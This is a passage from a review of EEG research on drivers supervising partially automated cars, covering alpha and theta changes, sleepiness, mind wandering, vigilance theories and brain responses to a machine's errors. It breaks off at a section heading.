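Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the road*, asked 28 people with an average age of 27 to drive a simulator for an hour and to supervise it for another hour. Half the group drove first. The simulated road was dark, with 80 to 100 metres of visibility and no scenery, and the simulator held the speed at 80 km/h throughout. In the manual drive, gusts of wind pushed the car sideways every 12 to 15 seconds, hard enough to send it into a parked car unless the driver steered against them. In the automated drive, the car corrected for the wind itself.

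Participants also had to watch for hazards. A white car appeared at the roadside every four to six seconds, and participants pressed a button if it stuck out into the lane, as 12 to 15% of these cars did. The automation made no errors, so supervisors never had to correct its driving.

Each person wore two EEG systems at once: a standard cap with 24 electrodes and a new grid of ten electrodes placed around the ear and on the forehead. The researchers could analyse data from 27 people, but from only 21 for the grid's frontal measures, because the other recordings were too noisy. All three rhythms were stronger under automation in both systems. The percentages below are the published decibel differences converted into ratios.

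| Rhythm | Increase under automation, cap | Partial eta squared, cap | Increase under automation, grid | Partial eta squared, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parietal alpha | 1.91 dB (55%) | 0.72 | 1.24 dB (33%) | 0.23 as printed |
| Frontal theta | 0.55 dB (14%) | 0.23 | 1.14 dB (30%) | 0.30 |
| Frontal beta | 0.69 dB (17%) | 0.28 | 1.18 dB (31%) | 0.40 |

The printed effect size for alpha in the grid is probably a mistake. The F value of 19.29 with 26 error degrees of freedom gives an effect size of 0.43, and the other five effect sizes match their F values. The corrected figure makes the alpha result stronger. The cap and grid gave similar results, which shows that the smaller grid works, but this does not replicate the effect because both systems recorded the same people at the same time.

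Steering movements are unlikely to have caused the difference in beta. Muscle activity adds power at beta frequencies and above, so the people steering against the wind should have had more beta, but they had less. The theta result is less certain. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that blinks may have contaminated it, since the frontal electrodes are close to the eyes.

Alpha also rose during both drives. In the cap recordings, it was 1.33 dB (36%) higher in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Half of that rise had happened by the second ten minutes, and alpha changed little after half an hour. Automation did not make the rise significantly steeper. The gap between supervising and driving was therefore about as wide early in the hour as at the end, which fits underload better than fatigue that builds up with automation.

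The pattern for theta was less consistent. In the grid, theta rose and then fell back during manual driving but stayed high under automation, so the two drives differed most in the last ten minutes. The cap electrode at Fz showed no such significant difference. Scanlon and colleagues speculate that manual drivers may regain some alertness because steering keeps them occupied.

They also argue that EEG reveals a loss of vigilance earlier than driving performance. Alpha and theta activity recorded by the cap differed from its starting level in the second ten minutes, whereas manual drivers did not weave significantly more in their lane until the fifth ten minutes. But the comparison favours EEG, because the EEG tests pooled both drives while the lane data came from the manual drive alone. A less noisy measure reaches significance sooner even if the changes begin together. Eyelid closure, which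 a camera can record without electrodes, differed from its starting level in the third ten minutes, as did most of the EEG measures recorded by the grid.

During manual driving, people with more frontal theta and beta strayed further from the centre of the lane (r = 0.59 and 0.62). Alpha best distinguished supervising from driving, but its correlation with lane position was weaker and not significant (r = 0.36, p = .068). These correlations compare different people, so they do not show that a particular driver steers worse when theta rises. They also cannot show anything about supervisors, who do not steer.

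### Four production cars on two interstates

*Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) reports the first Utah study, done for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American non-profit. It analysed data from 71 drivers aged 21 to 64, who drove one or more of four production cars: a Cadillac CT6, a Nissan Rogue, a Tesla Model 3 and a Volvo XC90. Most of the drivers had never used partial automation, and 24 of the 71 drove all four cars, on different days.

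Each driver drove once in each direction on two interstates, the fairly straight and busy I-15 and a winding stretch of I-80 with less traffic. The car's automation was on in one direction and off in the other. Each drive took about 20 minutes. After the first two minutes, drivers also did the detection response task, a standard test of mental workload. A small motor taped to the arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a switch against the steering wheel. A researcher sat in the passenger seat.

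Parietal alpha averaged 2.35 in manual driving and 2.24 under automation, a decrease of about 5%. The simulator result was in the opposite direction. The decrease was barely significant (p = .049) and accounted for 0.1% of the variance. The study had eight outcome measures, and a standard correction for multiple tests would have made the alpha result non-significant.

Strayer and colleagues interpreted the decrease as slightly greater engagement, partly because other measures seemed to agree. Drivers took 486 ms to respond to the vibration under automation, compared with 474 ms without it, and responded to 95% of vibrations instead of 96%. The researchers took this to mean that drivers were paying more attention to the road. But they acknowledged that the task cannot distinguish an overloaded driver from a drowsy one, since both respond late.

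Their claim that all the measures pointed towards greater attention is also wrong for the heart data. Heart rate was marginally lower under automation and heart rate variability marginally higher, which they list as signs of low arousal. Both differences were far too small to mean anything. The study had a 95% chance of detecting an effect that explained as little as 0.5% of the variance, so its best-supported finding is that automation made very little difference to alpha.

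The journal article *This is your brain on autopilot* (McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues, 2023) reports no change in either frontal theta or parietal alpha. The 2020 report gives no results for theta.

The article and the report almost certainly describe the same drivers. Both list 39 younger and 32 older participants, the same four car models and the same two interstates, and they share several authors. They should therefore count as one study, with the report's finding of lower alpha and the article's finding of no change treated as two analyses of the same recordings.

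The reason the analyses differ is less clear. A small change in how researchers clean the data or build the statistical model can move a p value of .049 across the significance threshold. For the 2020 report, the team corrected epochs that contained eye movements and kept them. In their later work, they also discarded epochs with implausibly large voltages, and a step like this could be enough to change the result. The disputed difference is about 5%, while the simulator study found a 55% difference in the opposite direction.

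### The same roads after six weeks of commuting

Drivers may watch automation closely because it is new to them. To test this, the Utah team repeated the comparison before and after a long period of practice. For *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 people aged 18 to 55 who commuted at least 40 minutes a day by highway and had no experience of Level 2 automation. Everyone in the earlier study had driven a Level 2 car, so this must be a new sample. *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0* (McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) is the journal version of the same study, so its drivers should not be counted as a third group.

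After an hour and a half of training, the participants drove both interstates with and without automation while the researchers recorded EEG. The participants then took the car home, commuted in it for six to eight weeks, and returned to repeat the test.

Automation had no significant effect on alpha (p = .63) or theta (p = .99), and practice did not alter this (p = .83 and .80). Averaged over both roads and both sessions, alpha was 1.74 µV²/Hz in manual driving and 1.75 under automation, and theta was 3.08 in manual driving and 3.02 under automation. Thirty drivers are too few to rule out a small effect, but a rise like the one in the simulator would very likely have been detected.

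Reaction times did change with practice. On the straight I-15, drivers responded to the vibration 45 ms more slowly under automation than in manual driving at the first session, but only 20 ms more slowly at the second. On the winding I-80, the gap stayed at 45 to 48 ms. Strayer and colleagues conclude that experienced drivers pay less attention to an automated car on an easy road than they did as beginners. The statistics overstate the certainty of this conclusion because the model treated nearly 60,000 responses as data points and allowed drivers to differ only in their average reaction time. Drivers probably also differ in how automation and practice affect them, and the sample for estimating those effects is only 30 people.

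The EEG could have missed a moderate loss of attention, since it barely distinguished driving at motorway speed from sitting in a parked car. To check that their measures worked, the researchers also recorded each person while parked, with eyes closed and with eyes open. Alpha was four times as high with eyes closed as while driving (7.09 against 1.74), so the electrodes clearly picked it up. But with eyes open and the vibration task running, alpha in the parked car was only 15% higher than on the interstate, and the difference was not significant (p = .23). The statistical test may partly explain the non-significant result, since its degrees of freedom suggest that the researchers compared the recordings as if they came from different people, which makes a difference harder to detect.

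Alpha was slightly lower on the winding interstate than on the straight one in both Utah samples, as expected if bends demand more visual attention. The differences were only 3 to 6%, and the one in the second sample was of borderline statistical significance.

The drivers' behavior outside the test sessions changed more than their EEG did. Cameras in the cars showed that the drivers used automation more than 70% of the time and triggered more system warnings as they gained experience. They also did more things unrelated to driving over the weeks, but this happened in manual driving as well as under automation. A recording made with a researcher sitting beside the driver may therefore miss habits that drivers develop when alone.

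### Why the simulator and the road disagree

| | Scanlon and colleagues | First Utah study | Second Utah study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 27 | 71 | 30 |
| Setting | Simulator, dark empty road | Two interstates | Two interstates |
| Length of each drive | 60 minutes | About 20 minutes | Same routes |
| Response required | A button press for badly parked cars | A button press every 3 to 5 seconds | A button press every 3 to 5 seconds |
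| Alpha under automation | 55% higher (cap) | 5% lower, or no change | No change |
| Theta under automation | 14% higher (cap) | No change | No change |

The simulator drives were three times as long, but a 20-minute simulator drive would probably have produced much the same result. The difference in alpha did not grow significantly over the hour, as it might have if supervisors had lost attention gradually. Length could still affect how sleepy people become.

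Novelty is a more plausible explanation for the result of the first Utah study, whose drivers rated themselves slightly more nervous and more excited when automation was on. It is a weak explanation for the second, because alpha did not rise after weeks of daily use. However, the test may still have felt new after the participants had got used to the car. They came back to a researcher, electrodes and a vibrating motor, and were not allowed to use their phones or play music.

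Strayer and colleagues suspect that real danger keeps people attentive. The nervousness ratings slightly support this idea, but they rose only from 1.68 to 1.86 on a five-point scale, and heart rate did not rise. Being in a real car evidently does not by itself remove every effect of automation on the brain, because Figalová and colleagues found a smaller P3a on their test track. But the track was less risky than an interstate. None of these studies varied the danger while keeping everything else the same, so risk remains an untested explanation.

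The effect of traffic is easier to check because the two interstates carried different amounts of it. If lighter traffic let supervisors' attention drift, automation should have raised alpha more on the quieter I-80 than on I-15, but it did not in either sample. However, I-80 also had more bends, which may have offset the effect of its lighter traffic. Neither road was as monotonous as a dark lane with parked cars, so we cannot tell from the Utah results what would happen on a road like that.

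The manual drives differed between studies at least as much as the automated ones. The simulator's gusts made participants steer hard several times a minute for an hour. People driving modern cars on an interstate mostly make small corrections, so automation changes their task much less. The wind may therefore have lowered alpha during the simulator's manual drive by keeping participants unusually busy, and alpha during supervision may have been ordinary. If so, the results conflict less than they seem to, because each team compared supervision with a different kind of manual driving. The workload ratings support this explanation only weakly, since participants rated the windy drive just 1.2 points higher than supervision on a 20-point scale. A third simulator drive, with manual control and no wind, would test the explanation directly.

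Reverse inference, or reading a mental state from brain activity, is also a concern in the simulator study because supervisors closed their eyes more than manual drivers in every ten-minute section, including the first, and closing the eyes raises alpha whatever a person is thinking about. If the printed eyelid figures are proportions, supervisors' eyes were closed 3 to 8 percentage points more of the time. Given the Utah finding that alpha is about four times as high with eyes closed, that would raise average alpha by roughly 9 to 25%. Eye closure could therefore account for a good part of the 55% difference, but not all of it.

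Supervisors spotted the badly parked cars as reliably as manual drivers did, even though they may have been closing their eyes more and so presumably missing some of the road. Accuracy was about 99% in both drives, and reaction times did not differ significantly overall. Scanlon and colleagues had also planned to compare the brain's responses to those cars, but dropped that part of the study after finding no significant differences between the drives or over time. The task was easy. Each car stayed in view for three and a half seconds, so a person could look away or close their eyes for a second and still catch every one. Higher alpha in these supervisors could mean that they had stopped watching closely, or that they had correctly judged how little watching the task needed. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test with a hazard that appears only briefly, or with an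 error by the car itself.

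## Sleepiness and mind wandering during long supervision

On a long motorway journey, a driver supervising an automated car may become sleepy, get bored or start thinking about something else. Researchers often group these states together as "fatigue" or "inattention", partly because all three can raise alpha power. But they have different causes and remedies, so a driver who has slept badly needs sleep, while a bored one may only need something to do.

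### Three states with overlapping signs

Sleepiness is the pressure to fall asleep. It grows with lost sleep and hours awake, and varies with the time of day. Passive fatigue comes from the task. *Analysis of Neurophysiological Correlates of Mental Fatigue* (2025) distinguishes it from active fatigue, which follows demanding driving such as heavy city traffic. Passive fatigue develops on monotonous roads, where a lack of stimulation leads drivers to disengage gradually. In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) argue that partial automation on a motorway has the same effect because it leaves the driver with very little to do. Mind wandering is a shift of attention from the task to unrelated thoughts, and it can happen to someone who is neither sleepy nor tired.

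| State | Cause | Signs in the recording | What the driver notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness | Lost sleep, long hours awake, time of day | Bursts of alpha with the eyes open, more theta, slow rolling eye movements | Usually feels sleepy, but may misjudge how alert they are |
| Passive fatigue | Long, monotonous driving with little to do | Often higher alpha; theta may rise or fall | Boredom or tiredness, often reported as sleepiness |
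| Mind wandering | Unrelated thoughts, more likely on an easy drive | Higher alpha, smaller P3a | Sometimes nothing until a question or an event interrupts |

A rested driver who is looking at the road has fairly weak alpha. As the driver becomes drowsy, alpha returns in bursts even though the eyes are open. Closer to sleep, it tends to break up and give way to slower theta activity, so a driver on the verge of sleep can have less alpha than one who is only drowsy. The eyes also begin to drift from side to side, and electrodes beside them record these slow rolling eye movements as long, smooth waves.

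Passive fatigue has no EEG sign of its own, and questionnaires do not isolate it well either. In *Beyond the time-on-task* (2025), people rated themselves significantly sleepier after an undemanding 45-minute drive, but their scores on a fatigue questionnaire rose only marginally. The paper attributes this to the questionnaire's focus on long-lasting fatigue. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, a decline in vigilance also makes a person more vulnerable to both distraction and drowsiness.

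### Signs of sleep in a 48-minute drive

Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, ran three simulator experiments at a NASA laboratory with 59 people in all. During one daytime visit, each person spent about 48 minutes driving a monotonous country road and 48 minutes supervising a self-driving car on the same road, in random order. While supervising, participants kept both hands on the wheel but never had to take over. The car slowed by itself for three pedestrians and three braking vehicles. In both drives, participants pressed a button when they saw a road sign.

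The second experiment repeated the first with new people, and the third let another group listen to music they had chosen. Participants kept their usual sleep habits for two weeks beforehand. Wrist monitors showed that they slept about six hours a night on average, so many of them were probably short of sleep.

After each drive, participants rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). They then took a five-minute vigilance test, which measures how quickly a person responds to a simple signal. A response slower than 500 ms counted as a lapse. Each cell below gives the average for manual driving, then for supervision.

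| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3, with music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rolling eye movements during the drive | 5.0 / 14.5 | 0.8 / 6.9 | 0.8 / 5.8 |
| Sleepiness rating | 5.4 / 6.9 | 5.5 / 6.6 | 4.7 / 5.9 |
| Reaction time in the test | 302 / 318 ms | 273 / 294 ms | 263 / 265 ms |
| Lapses in the test | 1.0 / 2.3 | 0.6 / 1.7 | 0.8 / 0.5 |

The strongest result is for eye movements, which showed a clear difference in all three experiments. The differences in sleepiness ratings were only just significant each time (p between .04 and .049), but chance is an unlikely explanation because they recurred in three separate groups. The slowing of reaction times is less certain because it was significant only in the second experiment, and the first had usable test results from just nine people.

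Flynn-Evans and colleagues point out that 36% of participants slowed by at least 15 ms, the average slowing that earlier research found at a blood alcohol level of 0.5 g/L. The comparison is unreliable for individuals because anyone's average can shift by that much between two short tests. The test also came after the drive, so it measured people's state at the end, not whether they missed anything on the road.

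EEG power did not differ consistently between driving and supervising in any frequency band. This result agrees with the Utah road studies but not with Scanlon and colleagues, who found a large difference in alpha power. The reason may be that the manual drive in this study, like those in the Utah studies, had no gusts of wind to keep drivers busy.

The analysis could also have missed brief episodes of drowsiness. Flynn-Evans and colleagues averaged power over four electrodes and the whole 48-minute drive. Even 14 eye movements lasting several seconds each would take up only a minute or two of that time. Their cleaning method also removed two seconds around each large eye signal, about 16.5% of the recording on average, which may have included some of the sleepiest moments.

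They did find a difference in synchronisation, which measures how consistently power at the four electrodes rises and falls together. It was lower during supervision in the delta band in all three experiments, and in the alpha band in the two without music. The researchers suggest that this coordination supports the decisions and movements involved in driving, so lower synchronisation could mean that the supervisor had less to do, without being any sleepier.

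### Whether supervision causes sleepiness or reveals it

Flynn-Evans and colleagues argue that supervision "unmasks" sleepiness that is already there. Both drives took place on the same day, so each person's need for sleep was about the same in both. Yet signs of falling asleep were three to eight times as common during supervision. They think steering had temporarily suppressed the sleepiness, perhaps by drawing on extra attention, and that supervision removed the stimulation of steering.

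If this is right, people who sleep less should show more signs of sleep when they supervise. The second experiment supports this prediction. Each extra hour of habitual sleep was associated with roughly 40% fewer slow eye movements during supervision, with a plausible range of about 10% to 60%. The first experiment had a similar but non-significant trend, and the third had none. Sleep history did not predict slow eye movements in manual driving, but this is weak evidence of no link, because manual drivers in two of the experiments averaged fewer than one such movement each.

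A better test is to compare rested drivers with sleep-deprived ones. *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness* (Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues, 2021) compared manual and Level 2 driving among 89 drivers on a Swedish motorway, by day after a full night's sleep and at night when they were sleep-deprived. Each drive lasted about two hours, according to *The eego™ sports project showcase*, a page by ANT Neuro, which makes the EEG equipment.

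Ahlström and colleagues had expected underload to make Level 2 drivers more fatigued. Overall, automation did lead to slightly higher sleepiness ratings, longer blinks, slower heart rates and more alpha and theta activity. The increase in sleepiness came mainly from the night drives, and by day automation had little or no harmful effect on alertness. This pattern, found on a real road, supports the unmasking account, but not conclusively, because a dark motorway also gives a supervisor less to look at, which could increase passive fatigue. Comparing rested and sleep-deprived drivers at the same hour would separate the two explanations.

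Automation can endanger a sleepy driver whichever account is right. Someone who would have stayed awake while steering may fall asleep while supervising, and Flynn-Evans and colleagues cite news reports of drivers asleep while using Level 2 automation. Which account is right matters more for prevention. If supervision mostly reveals existing sleepiness, a good night's sleep should protect a driver better than making the drive more entertaining.

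In the experiment with music, supervision no longer led to slower reactions or more lapses in the test afterwards, and the difference in alpha synchronisation disappeared. But supervisors still felt sleepier than manual drivers and had about seven times as many slow eye movements. Music may have relieved passive fatigue without reducing the need for sleep.

That reading depends on comparing different groups of people, because nobody took part both with and without music. Also, nobody in the music group slept less than five hours a night, while each of the other two groups had a few people who did. Flynn-Evans and colleagues conclude that music is not a suitable way to keep a supervisor alert. The eye movements persisted, which supports this conclusion, though the experiment cannot show how much music helps.

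### Levels 2 and 3 on the test track

*Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) looked for fatigue in 23 drivers during 17 minutes each of manual driving, Level 2 supervision and Level 3 riding. These drivers probably overlap with the 30 in the team's P3a study. Figalova (2023) appears to have released the recordings from that study as *Manual, SAE L2 and SAE L3 driving on a test track*.

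Drivers rated themselves 0.83 points sleepier on the nine-point scale after Level 3 than after manual driving (p = .039). Alpha power over the front of the head was higher at Level 3 than in manual driving (p = .016), and theta power was lower (p = .010). Level 2, which is supervision in the strict sense, did not differ significantly from manual driving on any of these measures. The analysis therefore gives no clear evidence of fatigue at Level 2, but with so few drivers it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

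Figalová and colleagues interpreted the higher alpha power as a sign of drowsiness and the lower theta power as a sign of reduced mental workload. But Level 3 drivers expected the car to alert them in advance if they needed to take over, so they may have relaxed, which also raises alpha. The two EEG results may also reflect a single change, because the researchers measured each band's power relative to the whole signal, and a larger share for alpha leaves a smaller share for the other bands. Theta fell at Level 3 on the track but rose with automation on the Swedish motorway, perhaps because reduced effort and growing sleepiness have opposite effects on it.

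### Three hours on the motorway

In *Assessing Drivers' Fatigue State under Real Traffic Conditions Using EEG Alpha Spindles*, Schrauf, Simon and colleagues had 55 people drive manually on a quiet German motorway for up to three and a half hours in the afternoon. Ten stopped early because of severe fatigue, after an average of 2 hours 23 minutes. The researchers compared the first and last 20 minutes of those ten drives. The drivers' average sleepiness rating rose from 4.3 to 8.5.

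They looked for alpha spindles, which are short bursts of alpha activity in a narrow frequency range. Their program divides the EEG into one-second segments, each starting a quarter of a second after the last, and finds the strongest frequency between 3 and 40 Hz in each. A segment can belong to a spindle if that frequency lies between 7 and 13 Hz, the peak is narrow, and the activity under it is at least twice the estimated background noise. The program then joins neighbouring segments of similar frequency into one spindle and counts how often spindles occur.

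The spindle rate rose by 90% between the start and end of the drives, compared with 32% for ordinary alpha power, and had the larger effect size (partial eta squared of 0.72 against 0.48). Spindles are probably the better measure because the detection method excludes weak, broad activity, including some muscle noise, that counts towards ordinary alpha power. Only the spindle measures distinguished the drivers who gave up from those who finished.

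These figures describe the marker in drivers who are almost too tired to continue, and are less informative about milder fatigue. Nobody in the experiment supervised an automated car, so it is unclear whether spindles would appear sooner under automation. Daimler, where several members of the team worked, used the method to develop its Attention Assist system.

The ten drivers who stopped knew that they were tired, but drivers can misjudge less extreme tiredness. Schmidt, Schrauf and colleagues (2009) found this in *Drivers’ misjudgement of vigilance state during prolonged monotonous daytime driving*, another analysis of long manual drives on a real road. Towards the end, after about three hours, drivers reported feeling better, but their reactions to sounds continued to slow, and alpha spindles, P3 and heart rate also indicated declining vigilance. Perhaps the prospect of finishing cheered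 them up without making them more alert. A supervisor who relies on feeling fine could make the same mistake, and would have no steering errors to show them that they were tired.

### Mind wandering on a familiar route

Mind wandering is harder to study because only the driver knows about it, and drivers sometimes don't notice it themselves. In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving* (Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues, 2017), nine people aged 18 to 29 drove the same empty simulated motorway twice a day for five days. The drives were manual and lasted 20 minutes each. Between the two drives each day, participants did a tedious attention task meant to simulate a day at work.

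A tone interrupted each drive at irregular intervals. Participants then indicated on a touchscreen whether their thoughts had been on the drive and, if not, whether they had been aware that their minds were wandering. The next tone came 30 to 90 seconds after they answered. The researchers used each answer to label the ten seconds of driving and EEG before the tone, and also measured the brain's response to the tone itself.

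Participants reported mind wandering at 70% of the tones. They had already been aware of it in 65% of those cases, and in the rest they had not noticed until they heard the tone. They reported more mind wandering on the second drive of each day than on the first, but their reports did not increase across days.

Before participants answered "mind wandering", their parietal alpha was higher and their P3a to the tone was smaller. The published model coefficients correspond to differences of about 0.86 dB (22%) in alpha and 2.9 µV in the P3a at the front of the head. Frontal theta and the N1 did not change significantly. Participants therefore seemed to detect the tone normally but give it less attention afterwards.

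When participants' minds wandered, they stayed closer to the centre of the lane and made fewer steering corrections. Drowsiness usually has the opposite effect on steering. Even in a manual car, a system that checks only for erratic driving could therefore classify a driver whose mind is wandering as attentive.

Alpha also rose by about 0.22 dB a day whatever participants reported, so it was not specific to mind wandering. The total rise from the first day to the fifth, 0.88 dB, was as large as the effect of mind wandering, so a threshold set on the first day could give false alarms by the fifth. Participants also rated their sleepiness each day, but Baldwin and colleagues did not analyse the questionnaires because the sample was so small. Sleepiness could have caused some of the rise in alpha, and some of what participants reported as mind wandering could have been sleepiness. With nine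 participants, the size of every effect is uncertain, however many tones each person answered.

These findings are good reason to look for the same alpha and P3a changes in supervisors, and to expect that some supervisors will not know their minds have wandered. The 70% figure should not be applied to supervision, because the road had no traffic and Baldwin and colleagues had designed the drives to be repetitive. Supervision could produce more mind wandering because the hands are idle, or less if the driver distrusts the car. The experiment also included no hazards, so it cannot show whether drivers missed more of them when their minds wandered.

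Whether alpha rises or falls during mind wandering may depend on the task. Baldwin and colleagues cite an experiment by Braboszcz and Delorme in which people counted their breaths with their eyes closed, and alpha fell before they noticed that their minds had wandered. Mind wandering probably cannot explain all of Scanlon and colleagues' simulator result. Even if supervisors' minds had wandered the whole time and manual drivers' minds never had, an effect of 0.86 dB would account for less than half of the 1.91 dB difference. This comparison is rough because the two teams measured alpha differently.

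### Why watching gets worse with time

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) recounts that Norman Mackworth first studied the vigilance decrement systematically in the Second World War, when he found that radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they watched. Supervisors of automated cars show a similar effect. Flynn-Evans and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which supervisors' reactions slowed over a 40-minute drive. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* (2026) that researchers still dispute the cause of the vigilance decrement after more than 75 years of study.

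According to the depleted-resources account, watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than it can recover, so a more demanding task should produce a steeper decline. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) cites experiments that found this when people had to hold locations in memory while they watched. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) adds that sleep deprivation seems to make the effect worse.

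The loss-of-engagement account assumes the opposite, that watching is too easy, so people begin to respond automatically and their thoughts drift. If so, lowering the demands should make performance worse, as *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* explains. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* objects that early versions of this account could not explain why people find vigilance tasks tiring and stressful.

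A third possibility is that people remain able to watch well but see less and less reason to make the effort. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that regular feedback reduced the decline in vigilance by an amount that depended on cognitive ability. Feedback gives people a reason to try, but it also interrupts a dull task, so the benefit could come from renewed engagement as well as motivation.

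Loss of engagement explains the driving results better than depleted resources does. On the test track, drivers rated Level 3 as the least demanding task, yet only Level 3 made them significantly sleepier than manual driving did. In Scanlon and colleagues' simulator, alpha rose no faster when people supervised than when they steered against the wind for an hour. If supervision is hard work, depletion could explain why Flynn-Evans and colleagues' participants had more lapses after supervising, but it would not readily explain why music, which gave them more to process, seemed to remove the difference.

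Loss of engagement does not easily explain the results of the Swedish daytime drives. Two hours of Level 2 motorway driving should have been dull enough to cause passive fatigue, yet rested drivers showed little or no effect. Manual motorway driving may already be so monotonous that automation adds little. Alternatively, low engagement may mainly harm people who are already short of sleep, which would fit both the Swedish results and those of Flynn-Evans and colleagues. Depletion could also explain the worse effects at night, since there is evidence that sleep loss worsens it.

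None of these driving experiments tested motivation directly, and most measured sleepiness or brain rhythms rather than how many road events supervisors missed over time. An experiment that rewarded supervisors for each event they noticed would help fill both gaps. If lack of motivation is the main problem, the reward should keep detection steady in both rested and sleep-deprived drivers. If sleepiness is the main problem, the reward should help sleep-deprived drivers only briefly, because people cannot stay awake indefinitely by trying harder.

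## Brain responses when the car errs or does the unexpected

An attentive supervisor still has to recognise the car's mistakes. EEG can track this recognition within a fraction of a second, because watching a mistake evokes a brain response similar to the one that follows making it. Few experiments have measured this response with cars, and their results differ on which component of it changes, partly because they used very different events. In one experiment the car waited at a junction when the participant would have gone, and in another it repeatedly ran off the road.

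### How the brain registers another agent's mistake

A person's own mistake evokes an error-related potential, which consists of the error-related negativity and a later positive wave, the error positivity. Watching someone else make a mistake evokes a similar pair. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* reproduces recordings in which the responses to one's own and to observed mistakes had similar positions on the scalp, whether the observer sat in front of the performer or beside them. It also distinguishes supervising people, which can involve social and emotional responses, from supervising machines.

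The usual explanation is that the brain predicts the outcome of an action and compares the prediction with what happens. Zubarev (2018) compared brain responses to people's own movement errors, negative feedback, and errors by a brain–computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into commands. In all three cases, the activity that distinguished good outcomes from bad ones came from largely the same regions, in the middle of the frontal and parietal lobes. Zubarev concluded that the same brain system receives information about an outcome whether it comes from the person's own body or from outside.

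If the supervisor expects the car to follow a bend but it goes straight on, the mismatch would evoke the negative wave once the car's path visibly departs from the expected one. A P3 would follow if the event is important enough to attract attention.

The reward-prediction-error account is more exact. As Bertheau and Herrmann (2025), in *Detecting unacceptable behavior of an autonomous vehicle using electroencephalography*, explain, bad news about an outcome evokes a frontal negativity that peaks after about 200 to 300 ms. Researchers think its size depends on this difference:

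prediction error = actual outcome − expected outcome

If a correct action counts as 1 and an error as 0, an observer who has learned how often the machine errs expects an outcome equal to the share of correct actions.

| Share of errors | Prediction error after a correct action | Prediction error after an error | More surprising event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.01 | −0.99 | The error |
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.7 | The error |
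| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 | Neither |
| 70% | +0.7 | −0.3 | The correct action |

In this simple version, the two prediction errors are always 1 apart. A brain response that depends on the signed value should therefore distinguish wrong actions from correct ones equally well at any error rate. A response to surprise ignores the sign, so it should be the same for both when half of the actions are wrong, and larger for correct actions when most are wrong.

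Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, describe an experiment by Pezzetta and colleagues in which participants in virtual reality watched an avatar make errors in 70% of its actions. Frontal theta power was still higher after errors than after correct actions, which surprise alone cannot explain because errors were more common. The role of surprise is still disputed, though, because many other studies suggest that error-related components depend on how expected an event is, regardless of whether it is good or bad.

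The N2 may belong to the same monitoring process, but it is not specific to errors. Bertheau and Herrmann note that new, rare or awaited events and holding back a response can all enlarge it. A supervisor who suppresses an urge to brake might therefore show a larger N2 even if the car makes no error.

### Surprise, disagreement, error and danger

A car surprises its supervisor when it does something they thought unlikely. The supervisor disagrees with the action when they would have done something else. They perceive an error when the action falls short of a standard, such as staying in the lane, and danger when somebody could get hurt.

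Surprise, disagreement, danger and error often occur together on the road, but one can occur without another. A car that always waits for very long gaps in traffic soon stops surprising its owner, who may still disagree with it every time. A car that brakes hard for a child the supervisor had not seen is surprising, and the situation is dangerous, but the car has made no error. A car that drifts at the same worn lane marking every morning makes an error that its owner has come to expect.

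If N2 reflects disagreement, a device that measures it could help a car learn its owner's driving style but would be a poor detector of hazards. Experiments can separate the four factors by changing one and holding the others constant, but no experiment with cars has done this completely.

### Errors by people and by machines

*Human or not human?*, an earlier experiment from Somon's group, compared supervising a person with supervising an automated system. Both performed a task in which distracting arrowheads surround a target arrowhead. Errors by either evoked a large N2 followed by a P3-like response over the front and centre of the head, but the P3-like response was smaller when the system had erred.

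Somon and colleagues suggest that complacency towards machines could explain this difference. They also mention empathy and the sense that another person is similar to oneself, which would enlarge the response to human errors without making anyone a worse supervisor of machines. The two explanations have very different implications for safety, but the size of the P3 alone does not show which is correct. *Human or not human?* describes the difference as not clearly anticipated and in need of replication.

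The response to errors was also weaker when the task was harder, for both the person and the system. Observers of a hard task may be less certain they have seen an error. Traffic is harder to judge than a set of arrowheads, so responses in a car could be even weaker.

The 2022 experiment was closer to a real supervisory job. Eighteen people watched a simulated aircraft that had to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and other obstacles made one side the wrong choice. The simulator displayed its choice and froze. After one second, participants judged whether the choice was correct. Over two days they saw 300 choices, 40% of which were wrong.

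Somon and colleagues found that the averaged response was smaller for errors than for correct choices over much of the scalp, although they had expected errors to enlarge both the negative and the positive wave. Theta power, however, was higher for errors, as in the virtual reality experiment.

Differences in timing could explain this combination. Participants had to compare the chosen direction with the positions of several obstacles, and some errors probably took longer to recognise than others. Delays that vary between trials blur an ERP but not a measure of power. If so, theta may be a better measure than an ERP for errors that drivers recognise gradually, such as a slow drift out of the lane.

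By the end of the experiment, early theta and alpha power had both fallen. The team had predicted that alpha would rise with time on the task, as it did in Scanlon and colleagues' hour-long drives. *Learning From the Slips of Others* examines whether the same family of responses depends on how far a person trusts the algorithm.

### Disagreement at a junction

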